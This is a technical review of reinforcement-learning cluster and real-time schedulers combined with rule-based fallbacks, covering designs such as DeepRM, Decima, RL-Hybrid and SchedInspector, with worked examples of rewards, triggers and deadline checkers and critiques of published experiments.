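# Combining reinforcement-learning schedulers with rule-based fallbacks

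## Learned schedulers, fixed rules and the ways to combine them

A scheduler assigns waiting work to machines. In a cluster, a group of networked computers that many people share, users submit jobs that each need some amount of processing power and memory. Jobs that cannot start at once wait in a queue. When a job arrives or finishes, or at fixed intervals, the scheduler picks which waiting jobs to start and where. Most schedulers in use follow a hand-written rule, such as "start any waiting job that fits". Over the past decade, researchers have also built schedulers that improve by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. A learned scheduler can fit its decisions to the jobs it receives, but it can also leave machines idle, do badly on input unlike its training data, or make decisions that nobody can explain. Many designs therefore pair it with a simple rule, called the fallback,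 that takes over under certain conditions.

Operators judge a scheduler mainly by job completion time and utilization. Job completion time is the time from a job's arrival to its finish, including its wait in the queue. Utilization is the share of the machines' capacity that is in use. Improving one measure can worsen the other.

### A cluster with four processors

Suppose a cluster has four GPUs, all free, and its scheduler makes decisions once an hour. One waiting job needs all four GPUs for ten hours. In an hour, four small jobs will arrive, each needing one GPU for one hour.

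The greedy rule "start any waiting job that fits" starts the large job at once. The small jobs arrive at a full cluster, wait nine hours and finish at hour eleven. All five jobs have a completion time of ten hours, measured from arrival, and no GPU is idle. If the scheduler instead holds the large job back, the small jobs start on arrival and finish at hour two, and the large job runs from hour two to hour twelve. The average completion time drops to 3.2 hours, but the cluster is idle for the first hour, which lowers utilization over the whole run from 100% to about 92%. If the small jobs had never arrived, the idle hour would have delayed the large job with no benefit.

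A work-conserving scheduler, such as the greedy rule, never leaves a resource idle while a waiting job could use it. A scheduler that holds the large job back is not work-conserving.

Reinforcement learning describes this situation with a state, an action, a reward and a policy. The state is what the scheduler observes when it must decide, which here is four free GPUs and one waiting job of a certain size. The action is what it does, either starting the large job or starting nothing (the null action). The reward is a number that follows each step, and the designer chooses it to express the goal. If the reward for each hour is minus the number of unfinished jobs, the greedy rule totals −50 over the whole run and the patient scheduler −16. Each total is minus the summed completion times, so a scheduler that maximizes this reward also minimizes average completion time. The policy is the function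 that maps a state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and nobody has to program it to leave room for small jobs. If small jobs usually arrive soon after large ones in the training workload, holding back earns more reward, and training makes it more probable.

DeepRM, an early system of this type, learned that habit. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a small network a picture of the cluster's commitments over the next twenty timesteps and of the first ten waiting jobs. The network could start any one of the ten or take a "void" action, which ended the round. After each batch of simulated runs, the training algorithm changed the network's parameters θ by a sum of terms α · ∇log π(s, a) · (v − b), where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in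 state s, v is the total reward that followed, b is the average of that total across runs with the same jobs, and α sets the step size. This update makes an action more likely if the total reward that followed it was above average.

With demand at 110% of capacity, DeepRM's trained network broke work conservation in 23.4% of timesteps, and the jobs it held back were nearly always long ones. At 130%, its average slowdown (a job's completion time divided by its running time) was 2.81, against 4.59 for the best of three work-conserving rules. The same network did worse than that rule on completion time, at 17.55 timesteps against 16.25. Only a second network, trained on completion time, beat the rule on that measure, at 15.08. DeepRM therefore did well on what its reward measured, and its results give no reason to expect gains on other measures. The results come from simulation, with synthetic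 jobs whose length the scheduler knew in advance.

Three years later, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to real software in *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*. They trained a scheduler called Decima for Spark, a data-processing system whose jobs consist of many interdependent stages. Spark's default rule runs jobs in order of arrival. A shortest-job-first rule gives every processor to the smallest job, which often cannot use them all efficiently, and a fair scheduler divides processors among jobs without considering which jobs would gain most from them. Decima chose which stage to run next and how many processors each job received. On a 25-node cluster, it cut average completion time by at least 21% compared with hand-tuned rules.

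Few deployments of learned schedulers have been documented since 2019. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) still class Decima as a testbed result in their review, *Machine Learning for Scheduling Decision Systems*. Among the studies they examined, they found four learning-based schedulers in documented routine use, all in industrial production and none in a computing cluster. Mohammad Alizadeh, a co-author of both DeepRM and Decima, writes in *Glia* with Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues (2025) that deployments remain rare after hundreds of papers because the policies are opaque and fail outside the conditions of their training. Glia is a rival approach in which language models design readable scheduling algorithms, so Alizadeh and his colleagues have some interest in stressing these weaknesses.

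### The case for each side

A rule takes very little compute to run because a method like shortest-job-first only has to sort the queue. An engineer can also read it, predict it and edit it. The DeepRM team conceded at the outset that simple heuristics are often easier to explain, verify and adopt step by step than a learned scheme. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a scheduling rule that had run in production for over a year on Borg, Google's cluster manager, and recovered on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. The company says the rule's readable code makes it easy to debug, predict and deploy. An AI system wrote that rule, so these advantages come from its readable form and don't require a human author.

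Rules can also be hard to beat. In *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026), which concerns when to switch power plants on and off, a rule with a single parameter came within 1.6–7% of the optimum, and the study treats that as the minimum a learned scheduler should achieve. The benchmark assumes perfect foresight, so a learned policy gains nothing from being able to react to surprises. *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2024) reports individual cases in which heuristics beat the learned model, with no easy way to tune the model to handle them.

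Ryu and Eo (2023), in *Network Contention-Aware Cluster Scheduling with Reinforcement Learning*, give three arguments for learned schedulers, all of which go back to the DeepRM paper. First, schedulers make similar decisions repeatedly, which yields plenty of training data. Second, a reward can express goals that are hard to write as a formula. Theirs penalizes the slowdown that jobs suffer when they compete for the same network, and favors keeping GPUs busy. Third, learned policies adapt. The DeepRM team wrote that a policy can fit itself to a workload if it continues to learn, and that a notable change in the workload calls for retraining. Ryu and Eo omit the condition of continued learning and call such agents highly adaptive even to "previously unseen circumstances".

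Later evidence favours the cautious version. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, a tool that searches for realistic conditions where a learned controller does badly but an established rule does well. It found such conditions for all three controllers tested, in video streaming, congestion control and load balancing, with losses of 43% to 64%.

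### Three reasons to hand over control

The trigger is the condition that passes control from the learned policy to the rule. There are at least three kinds of trigger, though papers on hybrids often refer to "the fallback" as if there were only one.

The simplest trigger depends only on the chosen action. In RL-Hybrid, the GPU scheduler of Ryu and Eo, a greedy rule tries to start jobs whenever the learned policy picks the null action. The null action is the only option when nothing in the queue fits. When something does fit, waiting may be a mistake or good judgement, but the rule tries to start a job either way. In the four-GPU example, it would undo the decision that cut the average from ten hours to 3.2.

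A different reason is that the policy looks unreliable, either because its input is out of distribution (unlike its training data) or because its results look wrong. Linux has a deployed mechanism of this type. Users can load their own scheduler into the kernel. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Extensible Scheduler Class*, the kernel returns every task to the default scheduler when it detects an internal error or when a task that is ready to run stalls. The mechanism covers any custom scheduler, learned or not. It reacts only to outright failure, so a scheduler that makes poor but legal decisions can run indefinitely.

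A fallback can also take over when the system is in danger, because even a sound policy has little room for error close to a missed deadline or an overflowing buffer. The Simplex architecture passes control to a simple controller before the system leaves the safe set, the states from which that controller can still keep the system within its limits. Researchers have proved safety results about this architecture.

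These conditions can occur separately. Unfamiliar input may arrive while the cluster is half empty, and a familiar rush of jobs may bring a queue to its limit. Some designs also mix them. REGUARD intervenes in "risky" states, but it defines these as states where the controller lost performance that a rule would have kept. This definition identifies the policy's weak spots and involves no physical limit. The difference also matters for interpreting results, because a low fallback rate, the share of decisions that the rule makes, may mean that the policy rarely declined to act, that its input was familiar, or that the system was lightly loaded.

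### Ways to combine a policy and a rule

Handing over control is one design among several, and a system can use more than one.

- Switching: at each decision either the policy or the rule acts alone. The Linux kernel switches the whole machine at once; RL-Hybrid switches decision by decision, which Ryu and Eo call multiplexing.
- Vetoing: the policy proposes, and a checker lets the proposal through or blocks it. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026), the system runs the next stretch of a learned schedule only if a test certifies that the strict deadlines will hold, and otherwise runs a reference schedule that already has the certificate.
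- Tuning: the rule makes every decision and the learner sets its parameters. Asenov, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Score*, let a learner adjust the weights of eight functions with which a cluster scheduler scores machines, and performance in a simulated cluster rose by 33% on average over fixed weights.
- Blending: the system executes a mixture of both outputs. REGUARD shifts the learned action by a bounded amount in the direction that the successful rule took, and leaves it alone in all other states.
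- Using the rule only in training: the rule serves as a teacher and is absent afterwards. Liu and colleagues describe a scheduler that first learned to imitate Heterogeneous Earliest Finish Time, a standard rule for dependent tasks on unequal processors, and then improved on it by reinforcement learning in a simulator.
- Rewriting the policy as rules: an algorithm fits something readable to the network's decisions. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) does this for supercomputer scheduling, with a decision tree, a chain of simple tests that ends in an action.

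A checker can only permit or block a schedule, so when it blocks one, something else must supply a replacement before the deadline. Liu and colleagues therefore treat checkers and fallbacks separately. They found fallbacks far easier to find in the literature than evidence that they produce schedules in time. One system in their review had a greedy backup that never ran in its tests.

### Stability and interpretability

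People who add a rule to a learned policy often say that they do it for stability, and the word has three meanings. In queueing and control it means that queues or states stay bounded. Decima's training shows what the opposite looks like: early on, bad decisions let jobs pile up into a backlog from which the policy could never recover, and the team had to cut the first training runs short. (When demand stays above capacity, no scheduler of any kind can keep the queue bounded.)

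Stability can also mean that performance does not collapse on unfamiliar input. Hè and colleagues tested Sage, a learned controller that sets how fast a computer sends data, on a fast link with occasional packet loss. Sage cut its sending rate sharply, and its throughput was 94% lower than that of BBR, a hand-designed controller, although Sage does better on ordinary benchmarks.

It can also mean that decisions do not oscillate, with the scheduler moving processors back and forth between the same two jobs. In Spark every such move takes time, because the system must shut down processes and launch new ones. A hybrid can itself cause oscillation if the system hovers near the trigger condition and control keeps switching between the learned scheduler and the fallback. The three properties do not imply one another. For example, a scheduler that always picks the null action never oscillates, but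 its queue grows without end.

Ryu and Eo present designs like RL-Hybrid as a way to combine the policy's adaptivity with the rule's "stability and interpretability". Their experiments measure completion time, contention and utilization, so they test neither stability nor interpretability directly. Stability, in any of its meanings, is a property of the running system, and a test or a proof can establish it even for a network that nobody understands. Interpretability is how well a person can explain why the system acted and predict what it will do. An interpretable rule can still run a cluster badly. Running jobs strictly in order of arrival is among the easiest rules to understand, but one large job at the head of the queue can block every small job behind it while GPUs sit idle.

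Readable rules can reveal something about the network they are paired with. Rules from REGUARD, for example, showed that a load balancer tended to send small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. But they don't make the network's own decisions any less opaque. In RL-Hybrid, an operator can say why the greedy rule started a particular job, but the rule acts only after the network has picked the null action, so the operator has to predict the network's choices to predict when the rule will act.

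## A GPU cluster test in which a greedy rule acts when the learned policy declines

RL-Hybrid uses its greedy rule only when the learned policy picks the null action, so its worth depends on why the policy picks that action and how often that choice is good. Ryu and Eo built the scheduler for clusters that train neural networks on many GPUs at once. In these clusters, two jobs on separate GPUs can still slow each other down because they send data over the same network, an effect the four-GPU example left out.

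### Contention between jobs

A training job that runs on several GPUs splits its data or its model among them, and the GPUs exchange results at every training step. If another job is using the network heavily, the exchange takes longer and the GPUs sit waiting for it to end. Ryu and Eo measure the loss with a ratio they call contention sensitivity:

CS = (ideal throughput) / (throughput when sharing the network)

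Throughput is the speed of training, and ideal throughput is the speed the job reaches when nothing else is running. A job with a contention sensitivity of 1 is not slowed by neighbouring jobs, while one with a value of 2 trains at half its ideal speed.

Contention sensitivity depends on both the job and its neighbour. Ryu and Eo profiled six models on their own cluster, with average network traffic ranging from 25 MB per second for a graph network to 2,672 MB per second for a GPT-2 language model. That GPT-2 job used Fully Sharded Data Parallel training, which saves memory by splitting the model's parameters across GPUs but increases network traffic. When it shared machines with a mixture-of-experts version of GPT-2, whose sub-networks also exchange a lot of data, its contention sensitivity reached 1.96. The mixture-of-experts job reached 3.00, which means it ran at a third of its normal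 speed. Beside a small image model, the sharded job's sensitivity was at most 1.35. Spreading the same two GPT-2 jobs differently over the machines reduced their throughput losses by up to 21.6% and 19.5%.

So a scheduler on such a cluster can have a reason to leave GPUs idle even if no new job ever arrives, because running two poorly matched jobs side by side may delay them more than waiting would.

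### The grid, the actions and the reward

The network's input is a grid with one row for each machine and two columns for each GPU in a machine. The left half has one cell per GPU, and each occupied cell holds the profile of the job running there. The right half describes waiting jobs. Ryu and Eo place a job at row i and column j if it could run on 2^i machines with j GPUs on each, for a total of j · 2^i GPUs (assuming the rows count from zero). A job that needs four GPUs can therefore appear in three cells, for four GPUs on one machine, two on each of two machines, or one on each of four. The grid stays the same size however long the queue is, which is necessary for a network with a fixed number of inputs.

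A queue of Q jobs has 2^Q subsets, too many for a network to choose among. The scheduler therefore takes K jobs from the head of the queue, each needing a different number of GPUs, and the network outputs either a list of machines for the jobs to start or the null action, ∅.

After each round the training program computes

Reward = −W1 · CS + W2 · Util, with W2 = 1 − W1

where CS is the average contention sensitivity of the running jobs and Util is the average utilization of the GPUs. A high W1 favours a quiet network and a low W1 favours a full cluster.

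Neither term in the reward measures how long a job has waited. Idle GPUs lower the reward by the same amount whether the job that could have used them arrived a minute ago or yesterday. DeepRM's reward penalized every step that a job spent in the system, so its void actions came from weighing one job's delay directly against another's. Ryu and Eo justify their choice by noting that lower contention goes with shorter completion times. This is plausible, but it means that training reduces completion time only indirectly.

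The published pseudocode starts both averages at zero and then updates them with the values of the running jobs and the GPUs, so an empty cluster gets a reward of 0. A full cluster in which no job disturbs any other has CS = 1 and Util = 1, so its reward is W2 − W1. That is 0.4 when W1 is 0.3, but −0.4 when W1 is 0.7. If the implementation matched the pseudocode, a policy trained with W1 above 0.5 would do best by never starting a job. The trained policies did start jobs, so the implementation presumably measures contention differently, for example as the excess over 1. This discrepancy doesn't affect comparisons between two clusters that both have jobs running, which is the case that matters below.

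### Why a policy may refuse a job that fits

Suppose that 24 of a cluster's 32 GPUs are busy and a waiting job needs the other eight. Starting it would raise utilization from 0.75 to 1.0. It would also add traffic to the network, and suppose that this raises average contention sensitivity by 0.2. The reward then changes by

−0.2 · W1 + 0.25 · (1 − W1)

With W1 = 0.3 the change is −0.06 + 0.175 = +0.115, and with W1 = 0.7 it is −0.14 + 0.075 = −0.065. Here is the same sum for each of the five weightings Ryu and Eo tried.

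| W1 | Change in reward if the job starts | Choice that maximizes this round's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.115 | start the job |
| 0.4 | +0.070 | start the job |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | start the job |
| 0.6 | −0.020 | null action |
| 0.7 | −0.065 | null action |

A policy that looked only one round ahead would start a job whenever W1 is less than g / (g + c), where g is the gain in utilization and c is the rise in contention. Here the threshold is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.2), or about 0.56.

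A real policy maximizes the reward it expects over many rounds, so it may also refuse a job that would earn a positive reward immediately. Suppose W1 is again 0.3 and a different eight-GPU job, one that adds no contention, will arrive in the next round. Starting the first job now earns 0.115 per round, while waiting earns nothing in the first round and 0.175 in each round after that. After three rounds, waiting has earned more in total, 0.350 against 0.345, and the gap grows for as long as the job runs. As in the four-GPU example, waiting is better only if the second job arrives.

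Ryu and Eo compare two schedulers built on the same trained policies. RL-base accepts every null action, and RL-Hybrid passes each one to the greedy rule. In the 32-GPU example with W1 = 0.7, RL-base leaves eight GPUs idle, while RL-Hybrid starts the job and incurs the loss of 0.065 that the policy had learned to avoid. Ryu and Eo don't say which job the greedy rule tries first or how it picks machines. These details matter because the layout of a pair of jobs can greatly change their losses.

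RL-base also includes a hand-written rule. The scheduler monitors the contention sensitivity of running jobs, and when a job exceeds a fixed threshold, it saves the job's progress and returns it to the queue. Ryu and Eo report neither the threshold nor the number of jobs stopped, so part of the benefit credited to learning may come from this rule. In RL-Hybrid, the greedy rule could start a job that the policy had refused, the threshold rule could stop it and return it to the queue, and the greedy rule could then start it again. The published design has no step that would break this cycle.

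### The test and its results

The test cluster had four machines with eight GPUs each. Ryu and Eo generated four traces (lists of jobs to run) from the six profiled models. The normal trace used all six equally. In each of the heavy, medium and low traces, two thirds of the jobs came from the two models in the matching traffic class. Each trace had ten sets of 256 jobs, and each job requested up to 32 GPUs. Ryu and Eo trained a separate policy for each of the five weightings in a simulator, using ten job sets for twenty episodes each, or 51,200 simulated jobs per policy. An episode takes less than a minute, so training each policy took at most a few hours.

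They compared the results with two established rules. Shortest remaining time first (SRTF) gives priority to the job closest to finishing, which requires an estimate of how long each job will run. Least attained service (LAS) favours the job that has received the least computing so far, so it needs no estimate. Tiresias, a GPU scheduler from 2019, uses a version of LAS that multiplies a job's running time by its number of GPUs and favours the lowest product. Sharma, Bhasi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dally* that this measure has a weakness when the network is slow, because a badly placed job accumulates GPU time while making little progress and so loses priority just when it needs better placement.

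The main results come from the normal trace with W1 = 0.4. The 90th percentile is the time within which 90% of jobs finished.

| Reduction in completion time | RL-base | RL-Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Average, against SRTF | 15.4% | 12.1% |
| Average, against LAS | 18.2% | 15.1% |
| 90th percentile, against SRTF | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| 90th percentile, against LAS | 20.7% | 20.7% |

RL-Hybrid had the highest utilization of the four schedulers, but its average completion time was longer than RL-base's. Ryu and Eo report the increase as about 3%, which is the difference in percentage points between the two averages (0.879 and 0.846). The relative increase is nearly 4%. The greedy rule thus removed roughly a fifth of the policy's advantage over the older rules in average completion time, but it did not change the 90th percentile.

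Performance depended heavily on W1. Without the greedy rule, policies with W1 at 0.3 and 0.4 balanced completion time and utilization reasonably well, those at 0.5 and 0.6 did not, and the one at 0.7 had the best average completion time but much lower utilization than SRTF or LAS. Adding the greedy rule raised utilization and lengthened completion times in the normal, heavy and medium traces. In the low-traffic trace, SRTF and LAS did about as well as RL-Hybrid, because jobs that hardly use the network have little contention to avoid.

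The gain in utilization is harder to interpret than the completion times. In the comparison across traces, Ryu and Eo define utilization as the number of GPUs in use divided by the total, so a GPU that is waiting for the network counts as fully used. An eight-GPU job that takes an hour alone uses eight GPU-hours, but at a contention sensitivity of 1.5 it takes an hour and a half and uses twelve GPU-hours for the same work. Starting such a job greedily therefore raises utilization partly by making the job run longer. The makespan, the time from the first arrival to the last finish, would show whether the cluster finished its jobs sooner, but Ryu and Eo don't report it.

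The choice of jobs also favoured the learned scheduler. Ryu and Eo sized every job to take one hour on an isolated cluster. SRTF does well when some jobs are much shorter than others, but here all jobs that had not yet started had the same remaining time. For LAS, equal lengths are close to the worst case. If two one-hour jobs each need the whole cluster, running them one after the other finishes them after one and two hours, an average of 1.5. A plain version of LAS gives priority to whichever job has run less, so it alternates between them and both finish at about two hours. Sharma and colleagues note that training jobs on shared clusters can run for days or weeks. On a mix of long and short jobs, the older rules would probably have compared better with the learned scheduler.

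It is unclear how much of this ran on real GPUs. Five versions of RL-base, five of RL-Hybrid and the two older rules make twelve schedulers, and testing each on four traces of ten job sets takes 480 runs. Even if every job needed only one GPU and the jobs packed perfectly, 256 one-hour jobs would take eight hours on 32 GPUs, and the full sweep would take 160 days. Many jobs needed far more than one GPU, so some of the results must come from the simulator or from shortened runs. Ryu and Eo don't say which.

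They defend the size of the cluster by citing a Microsoft report that 93.7% of jobs on some of its internal clusters needed at most 32 GPUs. That figure describes job size, but how much jobs disturb each other depends on how many share the machines and network at once, and a 32-GPU cluster holds few jobs. They did not test their claim that the design applies to large clusters "without any limitation."

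### Declining to act and being unsure

Ryu and Eo place RL-Hybrid in a line of earlier hybrids for video and network traffic (OnRL, Loki, HRCC and Orca). RL-Hybrid treats the null action as a warning, but there are different reasons why a network might decline a job that fits. It may have learned that the job will clash with its neighbours or that a better job usually follows. It may also be in an unfamiliar state, where its output is unreliable. The greedy rule can help if the state is unfamiliar, but otherwise it undoes a learned decision.

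The network's output probabilities could help tell these cases apart. The network might give the null action a probability of 95%, or it might give it 22% and each of five placements 15.6%. RL-Hybrid acts identically in both cases. Probabilities are an imperfect guide, because a network can give one action a high probability in a state unlike anything in its training, but even a crude threshold would separate a strong preference for the null action from a near tie. A policy can also be uncertain without choosing the null action. If it picks a poor placement to which it gave a probability of 22%, RL-Hybrid carries out that placement and the greedy rule never runs.

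The most direct evidence about the policy's refusals comes from comparing the two schedulers, which share the same trained network. In the normal trace, the one that accepted refusals had the shorter average completion time, so on average the refusals were worth keeping, at least if completion time is what matters. The greedy rule may still have been right to overrule some of them.

Research on other clusters also suggests that learned waiting can help. *Improving Learning-Based DAG Scheduling by Inserting Deliberate Idle Slots* (Duan and Wu, 2021) added the option to wait to a Decima-like scheduler that had run a stage as soon as a processor became free. Across different numbers of jobs, learned waiting cut average completion time by 3.0% to 5.6% compared with the same kind of learned scheduler without it, but slightly lengthened the makespan. As in the four-GPU example, the gain came from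 running short jobs before a long one.

The network in that experiment also waited for less time when jobs arrived closer together or when long and short jobs became more alike. The benefit grew as the load rose from 60% to 80%, because more short jobs got stuck behind long ones. Duan and Wu used no fallback and limited the risk in the scheduler's design, which lets it delay each stage only once and for no longer than the stage would take to run.

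*SchedInspector* (Zhang, Dai and Xie, 2022) schedules supercomputer jobs with nearly the reverse of RL-Hybrid's design. An ordinary rule chooses the next job, and a trained network accepts or rejects the choice. After a rejection, the rule tries again later. Average slowdown improved by up to 69% and average waiting time by up to 52%, while utilization typically fell by less than 1%. The small loss of utilization suggests that a learned refusal need not waste machines.

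One of the paper's examples explains why. Ten machines are free, and the smallest job in the queue needs twelve. A smallest-first rule picks that job and holds the ten machines until two more become free. The network rejects that choice, and by the next decision a job that needs ten machines has arrived and can start. The refusal prevents idle time here because the smallest-first rule is not work-conserving.

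Zhang and colleagues considered a different reward from Ryu and Eo's. It equals the percentage change in the chosen measure compared with the rule acting alone, so a rejection is rewarded only if it gives a better result than following the rule's proposal. Ryu and Eo's reward scores a refusal by its effect on contention and GPU use, regardless of what the greedy rule would have done. Zhang and colleagues' network also receives the number of times the scheduler has already rejected a job, so it can learn not to delay the same job forever. The trained network rejected few jobs when the base rule left little to gain.

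### Training without the rule

The greedy rule never acts in the published training loop. In each round, the simulator gives the network the state, starts the jobs the network chose, waits for the scheduling interval, computes the reward and updates the network. A null action during training starts nothing, so the network learns the value of declining in a setting where no fallback rule starts the jobs it declined.

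RL-Hybrid changes that cluster. Suppose a policy with W1 = 0.7 has learned to keep eight GPUs free for jobs that use little of the network. In training, these GPUs are usually available when such a job arrives. In RL-Hybrid, the greedy rule has already given them to whichever jobs fit, so at its next decision the policy faces a full cluster with more contention and no job it can start. It will have seen few states like this in training, since a policy with a high W1 keeps its own cluster emptier. The mismatch should be largest where the rule acts most often and smallest at W1 = 0.3, where the policy fills the cluster by itself and leaves the rule little to add.

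Ryu and Eo's results can't show how serious this is, because the 4% that RL-Hybrid loses on average completion time combines the effects of overruling good refusals and of putting the network in unfamiliar states. Training the policy with the greedy rule active, as other researchers have done in different settings, would separate the two effects. A network trained that way would also learn that the null action hands the decision to the rule, and it might start to use that action when the greedy choice is a good one.

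It would also help to know how often the fallback rule acts. Even the longer version of Ryu and Eo's four-page conference paper says only that it acts in "rare cases". It is surprising that rare actions would improve utilization so much, but it is possible if each greedy start keeps GPUs occupied for an hour or more. Without a count, we can't tell whether RL-Hybrid is mostly a learned scheduler with occasional corrections or a greedy scheduler frequently guided by the learned policy. Ryu and Eo also don't report repeated training runs or the spread across the ten job sets. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from different random starts, so this information matters more for the gap of three percentage points between two schedulers than for the 15% gap to SRTF.

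### Other ways to handle a refusal

The simplest alternative to a fallback is a different reward. In the 32-GPU example, every policy with W1 at 0.5 or below starts the eight-GPU job without the fallback. If RL-base leaves too many GPUs idle, an operator could retrain it with a lower W1. The network would still choose which jobs to place together, and it would train on the fuller cluster it has to manage. Ryu and Eo didn't test W1 below 0.3, and they don't discuss whether RL-Hybrid beats an RL-base policy tuned to the same utilization. The case for their design depends on that comparison, because if a lower W1 reaches the same utilization with shorter completion times, the greedy rule's only advantage is a quick adjustment that needs no retraining.

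A scheduler could also let a refusal stand for a limited time. Sharma and colleagues did this in Dally, a GPU scheduler without reinforcement learning. GPUs in the same machine exchange data fastest, GPUs in the same rack (a cabinet of machines) more slowly, and GPUs in different racks slowest of all. A job can therefore reject an offer of GPUs that are far apart. It accepts only GPUs in a single machine until a first timer runs out, then any placement within one rack, and after a second timer, any free GPUs. Dally sets each timer to the average recent wait of similar jobs plus two standard deviations.

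They compared this with two extremes in simulated clusters of 128 to 1,024 GPUs. Jobs that never waited were spread across racks and lost so much time to the network that, except in the smallest cluster, their makespan was worse than under Tiresias. Jobs that waited as long as necessary for the best placement did better than under Tiresias but worse than with tuned timers. With jobs arriving at random on an eight-rack cluster, average completion time was 33 days with tuned timers, 50 days under Tiresias and 57 days with fixed timers. The simulation modelled the distance between a job's GPUs but not traffic from neighbouring jobs, so its results apply to RL-Hybrid only by analogy. Still, RL-Hybrid falls back on never waiting, and that policy did tolerably only in the smallest cluster, which was four times the size of Ryu and Eo's.

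RL-Hybrid could borrow the timer directly. The scheduler would accept a null action at first, and the greedy rule would act only if a job that fits had waited too long. This would keep most of the deliberate waits and limit the damage from a bad one. It would also account for how long each job has waited in the queue, which Ryu and Eo's reward does not penalize.

Dongare, Khan and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent GPU scheduler, RLTune, in *Hybrid Learning and Optimization-Based Dynamic Scheduling for DL Workloads*. A learned policy ranks the waiting jobs and a conventional optimizer decides where to run them, so the optimizer doesn't need a refusal to trigger it. They report completion times up to 70% shorter, but this is a best case against different baselines on different workloads, so it isn't comparable to RL-Hybrid's 12.1%. RLTune also needs no profile of each job, whereas Ryu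 and Eo's scheduler has to measure every new job for a while after it starts to tell how much neighbouring jobs are slowing it down.

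## Comparisons on other schedulers: who decides, and how often the rule takes over

RL-Hybrid's greedy rule can act only after a null action. Other schedulers give their rules more or less power. In some, the rule can cancel any learned decision, while in others it makes every decision and a learner only adjusts its settings. How a scheduler divides control between the rule and the network limits both the harm a bad network can do and the gain a good one can bring.

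### A deadline test that can cancel the learned plan

Cars and robots run several neural networks at once on a few specialized chips (accelerators). Some of these jobs have hard deadlines, which the system must never miss. Others have soft deadlines, after which a result is still useful, but less so. In *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, a team at the University of Catania lets a learned policy schedule both kinds of job and uses a checker to protect the hard deadlines.

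Before the system starts, a program computes a reference schedule for only the hard jobs. Each job consists of the layers of a neural network, and some layers need the output of others. The reference schedule gives each layer of a hard job an accelerator and a time slot long enough for its worst-case running time.

Every five milliseconds, the learned policy receives a list of the layers that are ready to run, with their deadlines and their running time on each accelerator. It outputs a priority for each layer and a score for each accelerator. The scheduler turns these numbers into a plan for the next few milliseconds, and the checker tests four conditions:

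- The plan is valid: no accelerator runs two layers at once, and no layer starts before the layers it depends on have finished.
- Every hard job that the plan completes meets its deadline.
- The plan completes every hard layer that the reference schedule would have completed by the same point.
- If a remaining layer needs the output of a layer in the plan, that output is ready before the remaining layer's reference slot begins.

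If a plan passes, the system can still run all the remaining hard layers in their reference slots afterwards. This holds after every stretch, so no hard job can be late, provided the worst-case running times are correct. If a plan fails, the system runs the reference schedule for that stretch. It discards the plan's soft work and keeps each hard slot reserved for its full length even if the layer finishes early, so a rejection hurts the soft jobs considerably.

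The checker also rejects some safe plans. An exact test would take too long, because it would have to do more than add up the remaining work. For example, three six-millisecond jobs total 18 milliseconds of work, and two processors offer 20 in a ten-millisecond window, but the jobs don't fit because one processor would have to run two of them, which takes 12 milliseconds. The team therefore chose conditions that guarantee safety but that some safe plans don't meet.

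In simulation with six accelerators and a soft request every 40 milliseconds on average, the scheduler met 98.29% of soft deadlines, against 96.75% for the next best scheduler. With a request every 10 milliseconds, it met 81.41%. The next best scheduler, another learned policy, met 59.50%, and the best hand-written rules, which fit soft layers into the gaps of a precomputed schedule, met 50.74%. Those rules served some clients well and others not at all. The new scheduler's worst-served client got 62.05% of its results on time, below the lowest service target of 70%.

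Most of the other schedulers can't protect hard deadlines by themselves, so the team put them behind the same checker and reference schedule. This is fairer than comparing a safe scheduler with unsafe ones, but a scheduler that ignores hard deadlines will fail the check more often and lose soft work each time. Part of the 22-point gap may therefore reflect how well each scheduler suits the checker.

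The team defines the fallback rate as the share of scheduling rounds in which the checker rejects the plan. They chart it for each scheduler and call their own "very low", without giving a number. When they switched the checker off, 99.8% of hard jobs and 81.4% of soft jobs finished on time. With it on, every hard job finished on time and the soft figure was practically the same. Since each rejection discards soft work, rejections must have been rare or had almost no effect on soft jobs. Across 20 alternative reference schedules, the soft figure stayed between 80.39% and 81.93%, which supports the same conclusion.

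The rate is low because of how the policy was trained. Its input marks the hard jobs, and its reward subtracts 30 for each missed hard deadline and 0.11 for each missed soft one. Even so, meeting 99.8% of hard deadlines would mean one late job every 50 seconds in a system that runs ten hard jobs a second. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the fallback, even though the fallback added almost nothing to average performance here.

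### Learning how often to use the rule

A system can veto bad plans only if it has a test that recognizes them. Without one, it can still learn how often to rely on its rule. *A Hybrid Reinforcement Learning Framework for Hard Latency Constrained Resource Scheduling* (Zhang, Liu and Wang, 2025) does this for a mobile base station that sends data to eight or ten users and drops any packet that misses its deadline of a few milliseconds.

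In each one-millisecond slot, a policy gives every user a weight. A standard greedy algorithm then adds users one at a time for as long as the weighted total data rate rises. The weights can come from a new network, from networks that the researchers trained earlier in similar conditions, or from an expert rule that weights each user by the length of their queue. The system picks one of these at random in each slot. With one old network, the overall policy is

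π(s, a) = p1 · π1(s, a) + p2 · π2(s, a) + p3 · π3(s, a)

where π1 is the new network, π2 the rule and π3 the old network, and the probabilities p1, p2 and p3 add up to 1. Training changes the probabilities and the new network together and leaves the rule and the old network as they are.

Like DeepRM's, the update follows the gradient of log π(s, a). The derivative of that logarithm with respect to p2 is π2(s, a) / π(s, a), and likewise for the other probabilities. Suppose p1 and p2 are both 0.5, and the system takes an action with a probability density of 4 under the rule and 1 under the new network. The mixture's density is 2.5, so the two ratios are 1.6 and 0.4. If the result is better than average, the update pushes the rule's probability up four times as hard as the network's, and a further step makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. A policy thus gets credit for any good action it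 would probably have taken, even if the system picked another policy in that slot.

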